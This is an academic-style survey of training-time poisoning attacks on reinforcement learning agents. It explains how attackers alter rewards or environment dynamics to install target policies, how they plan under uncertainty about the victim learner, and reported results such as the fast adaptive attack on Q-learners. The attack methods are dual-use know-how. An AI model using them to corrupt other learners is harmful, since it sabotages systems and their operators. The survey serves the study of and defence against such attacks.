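# How attackers plan for an unknown learner when poisoning reinforcement learning

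## How poisoning changes what a reinforcement learner learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It learns only from this feedback, so anyone who can alter the feedback during training can alter what the agent learns. Doing so on purpose is called a poisoning attack, and the targeted agent is called the victim. To plan an attack, the attacker has to predict how the victim will respond, which depends on how the victim learns.

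### How the agent learns

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action the agent takes. Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on these attacks, writes it as six parts:

M = ⟨S, A, T, R, d₀, γ⟩

S is the set of environment states, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. R gives the reward for that move, and d₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

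A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's way of behaving: the probability that it takes action a when it is in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards with the later ones shrunk by γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten moves later than another counts for about a third as much.

The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

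Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it is likely to lead.

An agent that knew T and R could solve this equation directly. Most learners know neither and have to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, the algorithm that most of the grid-world studies below give to their victims, keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after each move:

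Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The first two terms inside the brackets add up to a new estimate of the action's value, based on the latest move. They are the reward r just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate shifts towards the new one. Suppose an action's entry in the table is −4, the move brings a reward of −1, and the best action in the new state has a value of −2. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the new estimate is −2.8, and the entry rises from −4 to −3.88.

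The agent must also try actions that do not yet look best, or it would never find out about them. Some victims take a random action about one time in ten. Others use a softmax rule, which can choose any action but is more likely to choose higher-valued ones.

In the Q-learning update, only the reward r and the new state s′ come from outside the agent, so an attacker can interfere with the update through these two values.

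### Kinds of attack

When Xu surveyed the field, most published attacks worked at test time, on an agent that had finished learning. These attacks feed the agent misleading input without changing its policy. For instance, noise added to a camera image can make the agent choose a bad action, but the agent behaves as before once the noise is gone. A training-time attack changes the policy itself, so its effect can last after the attacker has left. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a conference tutorial, defines a training-time attack as manipulating the agent's learning experience so that it learns a policy of the attacker's choosing, optionally with as little manipulation as possible.

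An attacker can combine poisoning during training with an attack after deployment. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned agent behaves normally except in rare trigger states, such as a road scene with a particular sticker in it, and the attacker produces the trigger after deployment. Xu points out that the two kinds of attack are also harder to distinguish when an agent never stops learning.

Some attackers only want the victim to do badly. The attacks in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, corrupt the rewards in a small fraction of training steps and leave the agent with a low-performing policy. A crude version flips the sign of every reward, so the agent learns to do the opposite of its task. Other attackers want to install a target policy, which is a specific behaviour the victim would not have learned by itself. Bector, Aradhya and colleagues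 (2024), in *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, call the first kind of attack destructive and the second constructive, and regard the second as more complex. That seems right, since there are many ways to fail at a task and a target policy is only one behaviour.

The remaining choice is what to tamper with. Reward poisoning changes r in the update above. Environment poisoning changes T, the way the environment responds to the victim's actions, so that the same action starts to lead somewhere else. (Usage varies: Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, apply the second name to both.)

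In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker often can't change a learner's rewards, because a robot, for example, may compute them internally from its own sensors, while anyone can alter the ground it drives on. The argument is weaker for a recommendation system, because outsiders can change its rewards with fake clicks.

Changing the dynamics can also teach behaviour that changing the rewards cannot, if rewards depend only on the state. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) wanted a learner on a 2 × 2 grid to walk in circles. With rewards that depend only on the cell, each cell would need a higher reward than the one before it, or the learner would do better to stand still. Rewards cannot keep rising around a closed loop, so this approach fails, but changing the dynamics did produce the circling. The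 limit disappears if the attacker can set a separate reward for every combination of state and action. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* shows how to construct such rewards to make any target policy the best one, provided the rewards are unbounded.

### An attacker on a slower clock

Rabinovich and colleagues were writing about teaching, and their example is a parent who fits training wheels to a child's bicycle. The parent gradually raises the wheels, which changes how the bicycle responds, until the child can ride without help. The same mathematics applies whether or not the learner benefits, and later researchers used it for attacks.

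The attack has two levels. At the lower level, the victim learns in its environment move by move. At the upper level, the attacker lets the victim train for a while, observes how it now behaves, changes the environment a little, and lets it train again. Each change, together with the period of learning that follows, is called an attack step and can contain thousands of the victim's moves.

The attacker is usually a reinforcement learning agent too, with a decision process of its own. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, write it as ⟨X, U, F, c, γ⟩:

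- X is the set of attacker's states. A state describes the victim's current policy together with the current condition of its environment.
- U is the set of attacker's actions, each of them a change to the environment. Changes accumulate from one attack step to the next.
- F(π′ | π, u) is the transition function: the probability that the victim's policy moves from π to π′ after the attacker makes change u.
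- c is the cost that the attacker pays at each attack step, and γ is the attacker's own discount factor, separate from the victim's.

The victim's transition function describes how its environment responds to an action. The attacker's environment is the victim, itself a learner, so the attacker's transition function F must describe the victim's entire learning process, including its randomness. An attacker can rarely write F down.

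The cost has to cover two aims, getting the victim to the target policy and changing the environment as little as possible. Xu and Rabinovich's groups combine them by comparing two processes. One is what actually happens at attack step i, when the victim follows its policy πᵢ in the altered environment Tᵢ. The other is the attacker's ideal, with the target policy π† running in the untouched environment T₀:

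Pᵢ(s′, a′ | s, a) = Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) πᵢ(a′ | s′)

P†(s′, a′ | s, a) = T₀(s′ | s, a) π†(a′ | s′)

In the 2010 and 2021 studies the cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence rate between the two, a standard measure of how far one random process departs from another. It averages log(Pᵢ / P†) over the states and actions that the actual process produces. Because each P is a product, the logarithm splits in two:

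log(Pᵢ / P†) = log(Tᵢ / T₀) + log(πᵢ / π†)

The first term grows with the change to the environment, and the second grows with the victim's distance from the target. Because of the averaging, changing a part of the environment that the victim rarely visits adds almost nothing to the first term.

Bector and colleagues object that a single figure of this kind cannot properly distinguish an attack with high accuracy and medium effort from one with medium accuracy and low effort. They report accuracy and effort separately.

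Attack accuracy is the share of targeted states in which the victim prefers the attacker's chosen action. With N targeted states,

accuracy = (1/N) Σₛ f(s)

where f(s) is 1 if the victim's policy gives the chosen action a higher probability than any other action, and 0 if it does not. The attacker usually specifies actions for some states only and leaves the victim free elsewhere. Xu and colleagues use the same measure under the name attack success rate. It records which action comes first, however narrowly: a victim that gives the chosen action a probability of 0.28 and three others 0.24 each counts as fully converted in that state. For this reason Bector's group also reports a softer version, the average probability of the chosen actions, which in that state would be 0.28.

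Attack effort is how much the attacker has changed. For an environment with M adjustable quantities h₁ to h_M, Bector and colleagues take the average size of the change made at attack step i:

effort = (1/M) Σₘ | hₘ(i) − hₘ(i−1) |

Other studies measure an attacker's effort as the distance from the original environment, which can give a different result from adding up each change. If an attacker raises a quantity by 1 and later lowers it by 1, the changes add up to 2, but the final distance is 0.

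Rakhsha and colleagues score an attack by the share of all the victim's actions that depart from the target policy, so a slow attack scores badly even if the victim eventually learns that policy exactly.

### The 3D grid world

Several of these studies share a test environment that Rabinovich and colleagues introduced. It is a square grid of cells, each with a height, and the learner moves north, south, east or west towards a goal cell. A move between cells of equal height nearly always succeeds. A move uphill will probably fail, and the learner may slip into a different cell. A move downhill will probably succeed, but the learner may slide further than intended. In the attack studies the learner receives −1 for every move, so without interference it learns the quickest way to the goal.

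In the later attacks, the attacker changes T by changing the heights of the terrain. In the 2010 experiments, the teacher adjusted the transition probabilities directly. On a 4 × 4 grid, it had to divert the learner from the shortest path to one that kept to the edge cells. It succeeded, and the learner needed four rounds of its algorithm, the same number as for finding the shortest path unaided. The teacher's total cost was 7.17 units, against 2.15 for helping the learner find the shortest path sooner. Rabinovich and colleagues picture the result as a terrain with a hole in the middle that the learner would want to avoid, although the teacher did not actually change any heights.

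Bector and colleagues also use a 4 × 4 grid, with a target path three times as long as the shortest one. Before an attack step, the victim trains for 80 episodes, each of which is one attempt to reach the goal. The attacker watches and records the last action the victim took in each cell, leaving a blank for cells it never entered. The attacker can see the heights of the 16 cells (a white-box environment) but not the victim's Q-table (a black-box victim). It summarizes the recorded actions in five numbers and feeds these and the heights into a neural network, which returns a number between −1 and 1 for each cell. The attacker adds these numbers to the heights, and the victim trains for another 80 episodes on the new terrain.

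Suppose one of the changes raises a cell on the victim's usual route, so that the chance of stepping onto it drops from 95% to 25%. If a failed move leaves the victim where it was, the step now takes four tries on average instead of about one, and the victim loses a point on each try. A detour of three moves over level ground is now the better choice. The victim does not switch at once, because its old Q-table still rates the direct step highly, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each attempt replaces only a tenth of the old estimate. It keeps trying the direct step until the entry for that step falls below the entry for some other action. Whether this happens within 80 episodes depends on the table's initial values and on where the victim's exploration happens to take it.

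The attacker then looks at the victim again and chooses the next change. The attack ends when accuracy reaches 1 or after 15 attack steps. Since no height can move by more than 1 at a time, a large change to the terrain takes several steps, and the order of those steps matters.

The victim learns as if nobody were changing its environment. Rabinovich and colleagues formally assume that at every stage the learner seeks the policy that would be best if the current dynamics lasted forever. Xu calls the oblivious victim the standard assumption in work on training-time attacks, and Bector and colleagues make it as well. The assumption fits plain Q-learning, because nothing in the update accounts for someone else changing the environment. It fits some newer learners less well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 work that some methods can recognise and adapt to shifts in an environment's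 hidden parameters, although these methods mostly ignore the possibility that someone is causing the shifts on purpose. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* lists the naive victim among the features that training-time attacks share, and predicts that defences will aim to break this assumption.

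## What the attacker does not know about the victim

The victims in these studies can be hard to predict even though they don't suspect an attack. To plan several attack steps ahead, an attacker has to know how the victim will respond to each change, and that response depends on six things the attacker may not know.

| Unknown | Example | Does it change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Q-learning, or a method that adjusts the policy directly | No |
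| Settings | Learning rate, discount factor, share of random actions | Usually not, though some follow a schedule |
| Initialisation | The Q-table before the first move | No; chance often decides it, but only once |
| Current internal values | The Q-table now | Yes, with every update |
| Exploration | The random actions the victim happens to take | Yes, fresh chance at every move |
| Environment | T and R | The rules change only if someone alters them, but each outcome is fresh chance |

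Xu and colleagues divide the last row further. An attacker may not know how the environment responds to the victim's actions. It may also not know how the quantity it can adjust, such as surface friction, determines that response.

An attacker may know the environment but not the victim, or the victim but not the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the original transition function T and reward function R but not the agent's algorithm or internal parameters (a white-box environment and a black-box victim). *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes two attackers that do not know the environment. The "monitoring" attacker knows the victim's algorithm and past policies. The "tapping" attacker does not know the victim either, and sees only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the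 victim and the environment.

Labels for what the attacker knows are hard to compare across papers. Sun and colleagues class the attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' work as "omniscient", meaning that it knows the learner's model, and Bector and colleagues class the attack as white-box. Yet Rakhsha and colleagues state that their attacker does not know the agent's algorithm.

### Fixed facts and fresh chance

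The victim's algorithm, settings and initialisation usually stay fixed while the attacker gathers evidence, so the attacker can in principle learn them. But an attacker who has worked out that the victim explores by taking a random action one time in ten still cannot tell whether the next action will be random. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021), which is about planning in general rather than attacks, uses the standard terms "epistemic" for uncertainty about which model is true and "aleatoric" for chance within a model.

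The victim's current internal values depend on its initialisation and on everything that has happened since, including thousands of random choices. An attacker that works out these values has to redo part of the work after the next attack step.

What counts as chance also depends on what the attacker knows. A computer's random numbers follow from the seed, so for an attacker with the seed, the code and a copy of the simulated environment, nothing in a run is random. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that knowing the seed need not make an attacker much stronger, at least in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. The adversary in the paper alters a small share of the training examples to make the learner fail on one test case. Earlier work had shown that this adversary can push the error close to 1 against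 a learner without randomness. Randomised learners can do much better. For every learner that keeps its random choices private, Chornomaz and colleagues construct another that does at least as well against an adversary who has read the seed as the first does against one who has not.

That result applies to learners designed to have this protection. Ordinary Q-learning lacks it, and a leaked seed would probably help its attacker a good deal.

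Learning about the environment can be easier than learning about the victim. A proof in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares how probable the recorded run is under two hypotheses about an environment's rewards. Given the same history, the learner's choices depend only on its internal randomness, so they are equally probable under both hypotheses and cancel out of the comparison. An attacker that sees the rewards can therefore estimate them without any model of the learner, but it does not learn from this how the learner will react when the rewards change.

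### Two victims that behave alike

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, and every episode ends after one action. There are no later rewards to count, so the Q-learning update moves an action's entry a tenth of the way (α = 0.1) towards the reward just received. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0. Victim A has the Q-table (0, 0.1) and victim B has (0, 4). Each takes the action with the higher entry, so both take action 2 every time, and an observer could not tell them apart by their actions.

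The attacker now makes action 2 pay −1. After one update, A's entry falls from 0.1 to −0.01, and A switches to action 1. B's entry falls from 4 to 3.5, then to 3.05, and so on. An entry that starts at q has this value after n updates:

Qₙ = (1 + q)(1 − α)ⁿ − 1

For B that is 0.03 after 15 updates and −0.07 after 16, so B switches after 16.

Suppose the attacker thinks A and B are equally likely, and wants to keep the poisoned reward in place for as few steps as possible. If it has to fix the length of the attack beforehand, it needs 16 steps to be certain of success, and 15 of them are wasted if the victim is A. If it can watch the victim and stop when the victim switches, it needs either 1 step or 16, which is 8.5 on average. Reading the victim's table as well would only tell the attacker in advance which victim it faces, and so whether the attack is worth starting; the average would still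 be 8.5 steps.

The example depends on how the victims choose actions. Under the softmax rule with temperature 1, A would take action 2 about 52% of the time and B about 98%, so a patient attacker could tell them apart by watching them before the attack. Exploration also makes it riskier to stop the attack early. If action 2 normally gives a reward of 4, a single exploratory try after the attack ends raises A's entry for that action from −0.01 to 0.39, and A goes back to preferring it.

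The formula also suggests which unknowns matter most. The number of updates is roughly ln(1 + q) / α. Halving B's starting value from 4 to 2 reduces the number from 16 to 11, while halving the learning rate doubles it to 32. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, found an even greater difference between misjudging a learner's starting point and misjudging its learning rate. Their supervised learner keeps a score for each of its hypotheses and multiplies the score by 1 − η whenever the hypothesis gets an example wrong. If the teacher, who chooses the examples in advance, misjudges the initial scores by up to 10% in either direction, the learner's final error is still at most 1.22 times what the teacher intended. There is no such guarantee when the teacher misjudges η, which in some problems leaves the learner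 with an error of at least one half.

In their experiments, the main cause of failure seemed to be that the teacher misjudged when to stop. They suggest fixing this by watching the learner's real progress, which also saves the attacker 7.5 steps on average in the example above.

### Planning with a belief

An attacker that can read everything inside the victim faces the decision process ⟨X, U, F, c, γ⟩ from the previous section, where F(π′ | π, u) describes the victim's response to intervention u. This form of F assumes that the policy contains everything about the victim that affects the next update. The assumption is reasonable for most of the learners that Sun and colleagues consider, because they update their policy from the latest batch of experience alone. It does not hold for A and B, which have the same policy but respond differently.

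For those two, the state has to include the Q-table. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this and lets the change in reward depend on the victim's current Q-table. If a learner stores old experience and trains on it again, the state would also have to include that experience.

Let h stand for all the changing values inside the victim, and θ for its algorithm and fixed settings. The response is then F_θ(h′ | h, u). If h and θ are hidden, the attacker sees only the victim's behaviour, o. It now faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner has to infer the state from incomplete evidence. The standard approach is to keep a belief b(h, θ), a probability for every combination of h and θ, and to make each decision depend on it. After intervention u and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

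b′(h′, θ) ∝ Σₕ P(h′, o | h, θ, u) b(h, θ)

P is the probability that a victim of type θ moves from h to h′ while behaving as the attacker observed. The sign ∝ means the attacker then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since θ is the same on both sides, evidence about it accumulates from step to step. Each update adds new randomness to the internal values h, so the attacker can become less sure of them even while it becomes surer of θ.

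Suppose A and B now take a random action one time in ten, so that each picks its less preferred action 5% of the time. The attacker initially considers A and B equally likely. It poisons action 2 and sees the victim take that action twice in a row. After the first time, A would have switched to preferring the other action, so it would repeat action 2 with a probability of only 5%, compared with 95% for B. The attacker's belief that it faces B therefore rises from 50% to 95%. Before the poisoning, both victims took action 2 equally often, so the belief would have stayed at 50% however long the attacker watched without intervening.

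Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) develop this approach for a benign case in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*. A mediator gives agents extra rewards to steer them towards a better outcome, without knowing the rule they use to update their policies. It has a finite list of candidate rules and a simulator for each, and Huang and colleagues assume that the true rule is on the list. The mediator plans in the simulators and then gets one attempt with the real agents. It can see the agents' policies, so only the rule is hidden, and its belief consists of one probability for each candidate.

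In one experiment, two agents play a game in which they earn the highest reward if both hunt a stag, but they often settle for gathering food. Their learning rate varies randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator does not know which. The table shows, for each plan, the share of runs that came within 0.01 of the goal and the payments the mediator made.

| Mediator's plan | Success, average rate 0.7 | Cost | Success, average rate 1.0 | Cost |
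|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Built for 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Based on a belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The plan built for fast learners nearly always fails on slow ones. The belief-based plan avoids most of those failures, and it costs only a little more than the fast-learner plan when the learner is fast. The most reliable plan is the one built for slow learners, which succeeds at least 99% of the time with either kind. An attacker who cared only about success would choose it and accept the higher payments.

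Another experiment shows that the choice of intervention affects how quickly agents' types can be identified. Each of its ten agents is one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. All three types behave identically while the payments are small, but two of them start to learn more slowly once the payments pass a threshold. Exploration designed to tell the types apart identified them with almost 100% accuracy after 30 steps, while random exploration took more than 300.

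With so many candidate rules, Huang and colleagues give up tracking the full belief over them. Their mediator explores first, picks the most likely rule, and then plans as if that rule were certain. An attacker on a Q-learner would face the same difficulty much sooner. A victim on the 4 × 4 grid has 64 numbers in its table, and if each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁶⁴ possible tables.

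### Three goals that can disagree

Even with a perfect belief, the attacker has to decide what it wants from a plan. Let J(σ, v) be the expected result of plan σ against victim v, with the value of success and the cost of the attack both counted. Three goals are common in planning under uncertainty:

- Best average result: maximise Σᵥ b(v) J(σ, v).
- Best worst case: maximise minᵥ J(σ, v) over every victim the attacker considers possible. How probable each one is makes no difference.
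- Success with a stated probability: find the cheapest σ that succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ under the belief.

They disagree in an example that adds a victim C, which has the table (0, 1) and switches after 7 updates. The attacker assigns a probability of 70% to A, 25% to C and 5% to B. A success earns 20 points, each poisoned step subtracts 1, and the attacker must choose the number of steps in advance.

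| Poisoned steps | Average result | Worst result | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | −1 | 70% |
| 7 | 12 | −7 | 95% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

One step gives the best average result, because it takes little effort and is usually enough. An attacker that wants at least a 90% chance of success needs 7 steps. Planning for the worst case takes 16, because of a victim with a probability of only 5%.

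The gap between the average and the worst case narrows as success becomes more valuable. When success is worth more than 180 points, the 16-step plan also has the best average. Huang and colleagues prove something similar for their mediator, which maximises an average. If some plan works very well against every candidate, a large enough weight on success ensures that the mediator's plan also keeps the worst shortfall small. The required weight grows with the number of candidates, because failure against one candidate in a hundred barely affects the average.

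The stated-probability goal has a version called value at risk for results that are a matter of degree. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it using the set of models in which a policy's expected return is at least z, and measures how much of the belief falls in that set. Using the expected return averages out luck within each model. Rigter and colleagues apply a related measure to the total return of a run, so a plan can score badly because of an unlucky run as well as a wrong guess about the model. Neither paper is about poisoning, but the second measure seems to suit an attacker with one chance at one victim better, because unlucky exploration can ruin an attack even when the attacker has understood the learner correctly.

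### When the victim's policy is fixed, or the victim is the one in doubt

The attacker's problem is much easier when the victim has stopped learning. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) study a victim with a fixed policy. The attacker does not know which action the victim will draw from that policy next, or how the environment will respond, but it cannot change the policy. It can interfere at four points in each move, by altering the state or the victim's observation, action or reward. McMahan and colleagues show that the attacker needs to remember only what has happened within the current move, so its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can solve efficiently.

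An attacker facing a fixed policy does not need to know the policy at the start, because it can learn what works by attacking over many episodes. But if the victim is still training, its policy changes between episodes, partly because of the attack, so what the attacker has learned goes out of date.

The uncertainty can also be on the victim's side. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose an attack that creates it on purpose. There are several possible true environments, and X is the transition function of the actual one. The attacker makes the victim train on a false one, Y, which it draws at random. It sets the probabilities so that Y reveals as little as possible about X, within a limit on the average cost:

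minimise I(X; Y), subject to E[C(X → Y)] ≤ B

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much you learn about X from knowing Y, and B is the budget. In one example, one side sends drones to find out whether its opponent has an unlimited air defence. The opponent in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to show a defence during the probing, whatever it has, so if the odds of an unlimited defence were even before the probing, they are still even afterwards.

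A victim that knows about the attack, including the exact probabilities, may still be unable to undo it. Suppose that each true environment has its own best policy and that any other policy loses more than ε there. Lu and colleagues prove that the victim's expected loss is then at least ε times the probability that its best guess about the true environment X is wrong. If there are two equally likely environments and Y reveals nothing about X, the bound is ε/2. No defence can reduce the expected loss below the bound, so the attacker does not need to predict how the victim learns. However, the attack is destructive, and the bound would not help an attacker install a target policy.

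### Does any poisoning attack keep a belief over learners?

No published poisoning attack seems to do this. The mathematics has long been available, and Huang and colleagues apply it to learners whose update rule is unknown, but their mediator offers agents incentives rather than poisoning them.

Attackers in the poisoning literature usually rely on a single estimate of the victim. Xu and colleagues compress the victim's recent behaviour into one list of numbers, and the tapping attacker of Sun and colleagues keeps one imitation of the victim's policy and uses it to predict the next update. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) handles an unknown update rule by training an attack strategy once, on a simulated version of the problem, and applying it in all later rounds. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker does not need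 to know the victim's learning algorithm. Bector and colleagues aim to reduce the effect of the uncertainty by changing how far ahead the attacker plans, also without a belief over possible victims.

*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attack with two explicit measures of uncertainty, but neither gives a probability that the victim is one kind of learner or another. The attack targets a simpler kind of learner, which chooses among options from a description of each one and has no later states to plan for. The attacker alters the descriptions. It fits one model of the victim to a sliding window of recent choices and refits it at intervals. The first uncertainty measure is part of this model and approximates the victim's own uncertainty about its rewards, which affects what the victim explores. For the second, the attacker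 predicts how well different attack settings will work using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction.

An attacker that relies on a single estimate of the victim can choose the wrong number of poisoned steps, even if the estimate is right on average. An attacker that cannot tell A from B might take the mean of their tables, (0, 2.05), and calculate that the victim will switch after 11 poisoned steps. If it commits to 11, it wastes 10 steps on A and stops 5 steps too early for B.

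## What seeing inside the learner is worth

An attacker that can read the victim's Q-table doesn't have to guess whether it faces victim A or victim B. Two papers from 2020 help to estimate how much having to guess hurts an attacker, because each compares an attacker that knows a lot about its victim with one that knows less or uses less of what it knows. Zhang, Ma and colleagues poison the rewards of a Q-learner in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, and Sun and colleagues attack learners built from neural networks.

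### An attacker that reads the Q-table

The attacker in the first paper sits between the environment and the victim. On every move it sees the victim's state, action, next state and reward, as well as the whole Q-table. It then adds an amount δ to the reward before the victim receives it, where δ may be positive or negative but cannot exceed Δ in size. Both the environment and the victim are white-box, meaning the attacker also knows the environment and the victim's algorithm and settings, and only future random choices are hidden from it.

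Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as a control problem with this state:

ξ = (s, a, s′, r, Q)

An attack strategy is a rule that turns ξ into a choice of δ. The attacker wants the victim to adopt the target policy as soon as possible and keep to it, so it minimises the expected number of moves at which the Q-table does not yet favour that policy:

minimise E Σₜ 1[Qₜ ∉ Q†]

Q† is the set of all tables in which a desired action has the highest entry in every targeted state. An adaptive attack may use everything in ξ, while a non-adaptive attack may use only s, a and s′. A non-adaptive attack therefore amounts to a fixed list of reward changes that applies throughout training.

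Victims A and B show what the table adds. Suppose that action 2 normally pays 4, so that lowering its reward to −1 is a change of δ = −5. This change made A switch after one update and B after 16. An attacker that can see the tables could instead calculate the change that puts action 2 just below action 1 in a single update. The learning rate scales down every reward on its way into the table, so the calculation is

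δ = (wanted entry − entry after a normal update) / α

With α at 0.1 and a target entry of −0.01, the attacker needs a poison of −5 for A and −40.1 for B. An attacker that could not tell the two apart could apply −40.1 to either and still finish in one update. Seeing the table therefore lets the attacker use less poison here, but doesn't make the attack faster. It saves time only in larger environments, where the attacker first has to get the victim to the right place.

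### When the table is no help

If Δ is small enough, no attack can hold the victim to the target policy, whatever the attacker sees. Adding Δ to every reward raises every value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which comes to Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no sequence of changes within the limit can keep an entry further than this from its true value. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can push one entry up and the other down by this amount. Let g be the largest gap in value that the target policy has to reverse. The attack must eventually fail if

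Δ < (1 − γ) g / 2

The proof requires that the learning rate shrink suitably over time and that the victim never stop trying every action in every state. It also gives no upper bound on how long the victim takes to become safe, so the victim might follow the target policy for a long time before the attacker loses control.

In the other direction, a non-adaptive attack is sure to succeed eventually if

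Δ > (1 + γ) g / 2

The attack raises the desired entries by slightly more than half the gap and lowers the others by the same amount. Moving an entry by x can require changing the reward by up to (1 + γ)x, because the change must include x for the entry itself and up to γx to offset the altered value of the next state.

The theory gives no result for the wide range between the two limits. The upper limit is 19 times the lower one when γ is 0.9, and 199 times when γ is 0.99.

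Zhang's group infer from the lower limit that a victim can be defended by designing rewards that make the best action in each state far better than the next best. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the two, the victim eventually learns its original best policy in full. This defence is weak for a far-sighted victim, because at a γ of 0.99 the safe limit is only 1/200 of that gap.

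The running example is a corridor of five cells with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the victim to walk into the wall in the leftmost cell and to move right everywhere else. In the leftmost cell, moving right is worth 0.385 and walking into the wall is worth 0.247, a gap of 0.139. An attacker limited to changes below 0.0069 must eventually fail, and one that can make changes above 0.132 can succeed.

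### Leading the victim to the right cell

The victim starts next to the goal. Under the non-adaptive attack it soon learns to move right, which is what the attacker wants in every cell but the leftmost. To learn the remaining action it has to visit the leftmost cell, which it can now reach only by exploring. It takes a random action one time in ten and half of those go left, so it moves left 5% of the time, or once for every 19 moves towards the goal. Solving the recursion that Zhang and colleagues give for this walk shows that the victim needs about 8,000 moves on average to reach the leftmost cell, and each extra cell in the corridor multiplies that number by about 19.

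The "fast adaptive attack" avoids the wait by first teaching the victim a temporary policy. The attacker makes moving left look best in every cell, so the victim walks to the far end. There it makes walking into the wall look best. It then teaches the victim to move right in the next cell, and continues cell by cell back towards the start. On each move it calculates δ from the table much as in the example of A and B, raising a desired action just above the others or lowering an undesired one just below them.

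The order in which the attacker targets the cells matters. If the attacker first taught the victim to move right in the second cell from the left, the victim would turn round there and hardly ever reach the leftmost cell. The attack therefore starts with the targeted states furthest from the start, then leads the victim to each of the others without changing the finished ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid worlds this attack needs a number of moves that is polynomial in the number of states. Doubling the number of states then multiplies the number of moves by a fixed factor, whereas under exponential growth adding a single state would do so. The proof has two demanding conditions: Δ must be so large that it never limits the attacker, and there must be few targeted states. Each additional targeted state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration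 rate, which is 20 for the corridor victim. For the bound to stay polynomial, the number of targeted states can therefore grow only as fast as the logarithm of the total number of states.

Zhang's group prove less about non-adaptive attacks than their abstract suggests when it says that these "require exponential steps". They prove an upper bound for one particular non-adaptive attack, not that every such attack must be so slow. The bound depends on how long the victim takes to try every action in every state, and that time can be exponential, as it is in the corridor.

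### How large the gap is in practice

In the corridor, the non-adaptive attack took 9,430 moves on average over 1,000 runs, with Δ at 0.2. This is close to the 8,000 moves needed to reach the leftmost cell, so the attack probably spends most of its time waiting for that to happen. The fast adaptive attack took 30.4 moves with Δ at 1. It was about 310 times as quick, but it could also make changes five times as large.

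Zhang and colleagues also compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks at equal limits, using the best attacks they could find. At a Δ of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones. At a Δ of 1, the best adaptive attack needed only 13 moves, while the larger limit had improved the non-adaptive attacks only slightly. With Δ at 2 and environments of 3 to 12 states, the number of moves needed grew roughly exponentially with length for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive attacks. At equal limits, then, adaptive attacks do better only when the attacker can overturn the victim's preferences within a few updates, so an attacker limited to subtle changes would gain little from seeing the table.

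The attacks at 0.1 succeeded even though the upper limit for this corridor is 0.132, so a defender can't assume that attacks below the limit will fail.

Full knowledge also did not guarantee a good plan. Zhang's group trained some attackers with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and let them observe everything in ξ. In four tests, on two corridors and on a 10 × 10 grid with two targets, TD3 trained from scratch never taught the victim all the target actions. The group suspects that it rarely steered the victim into the less visited target states. TD3 did much better when it started from the fast adaptive attack and learned to adjust it. For one of the grid targets, it needed about 500 moves, compared with about 1,000 for the fast adaptive attack alone.

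### Diverting a neural network

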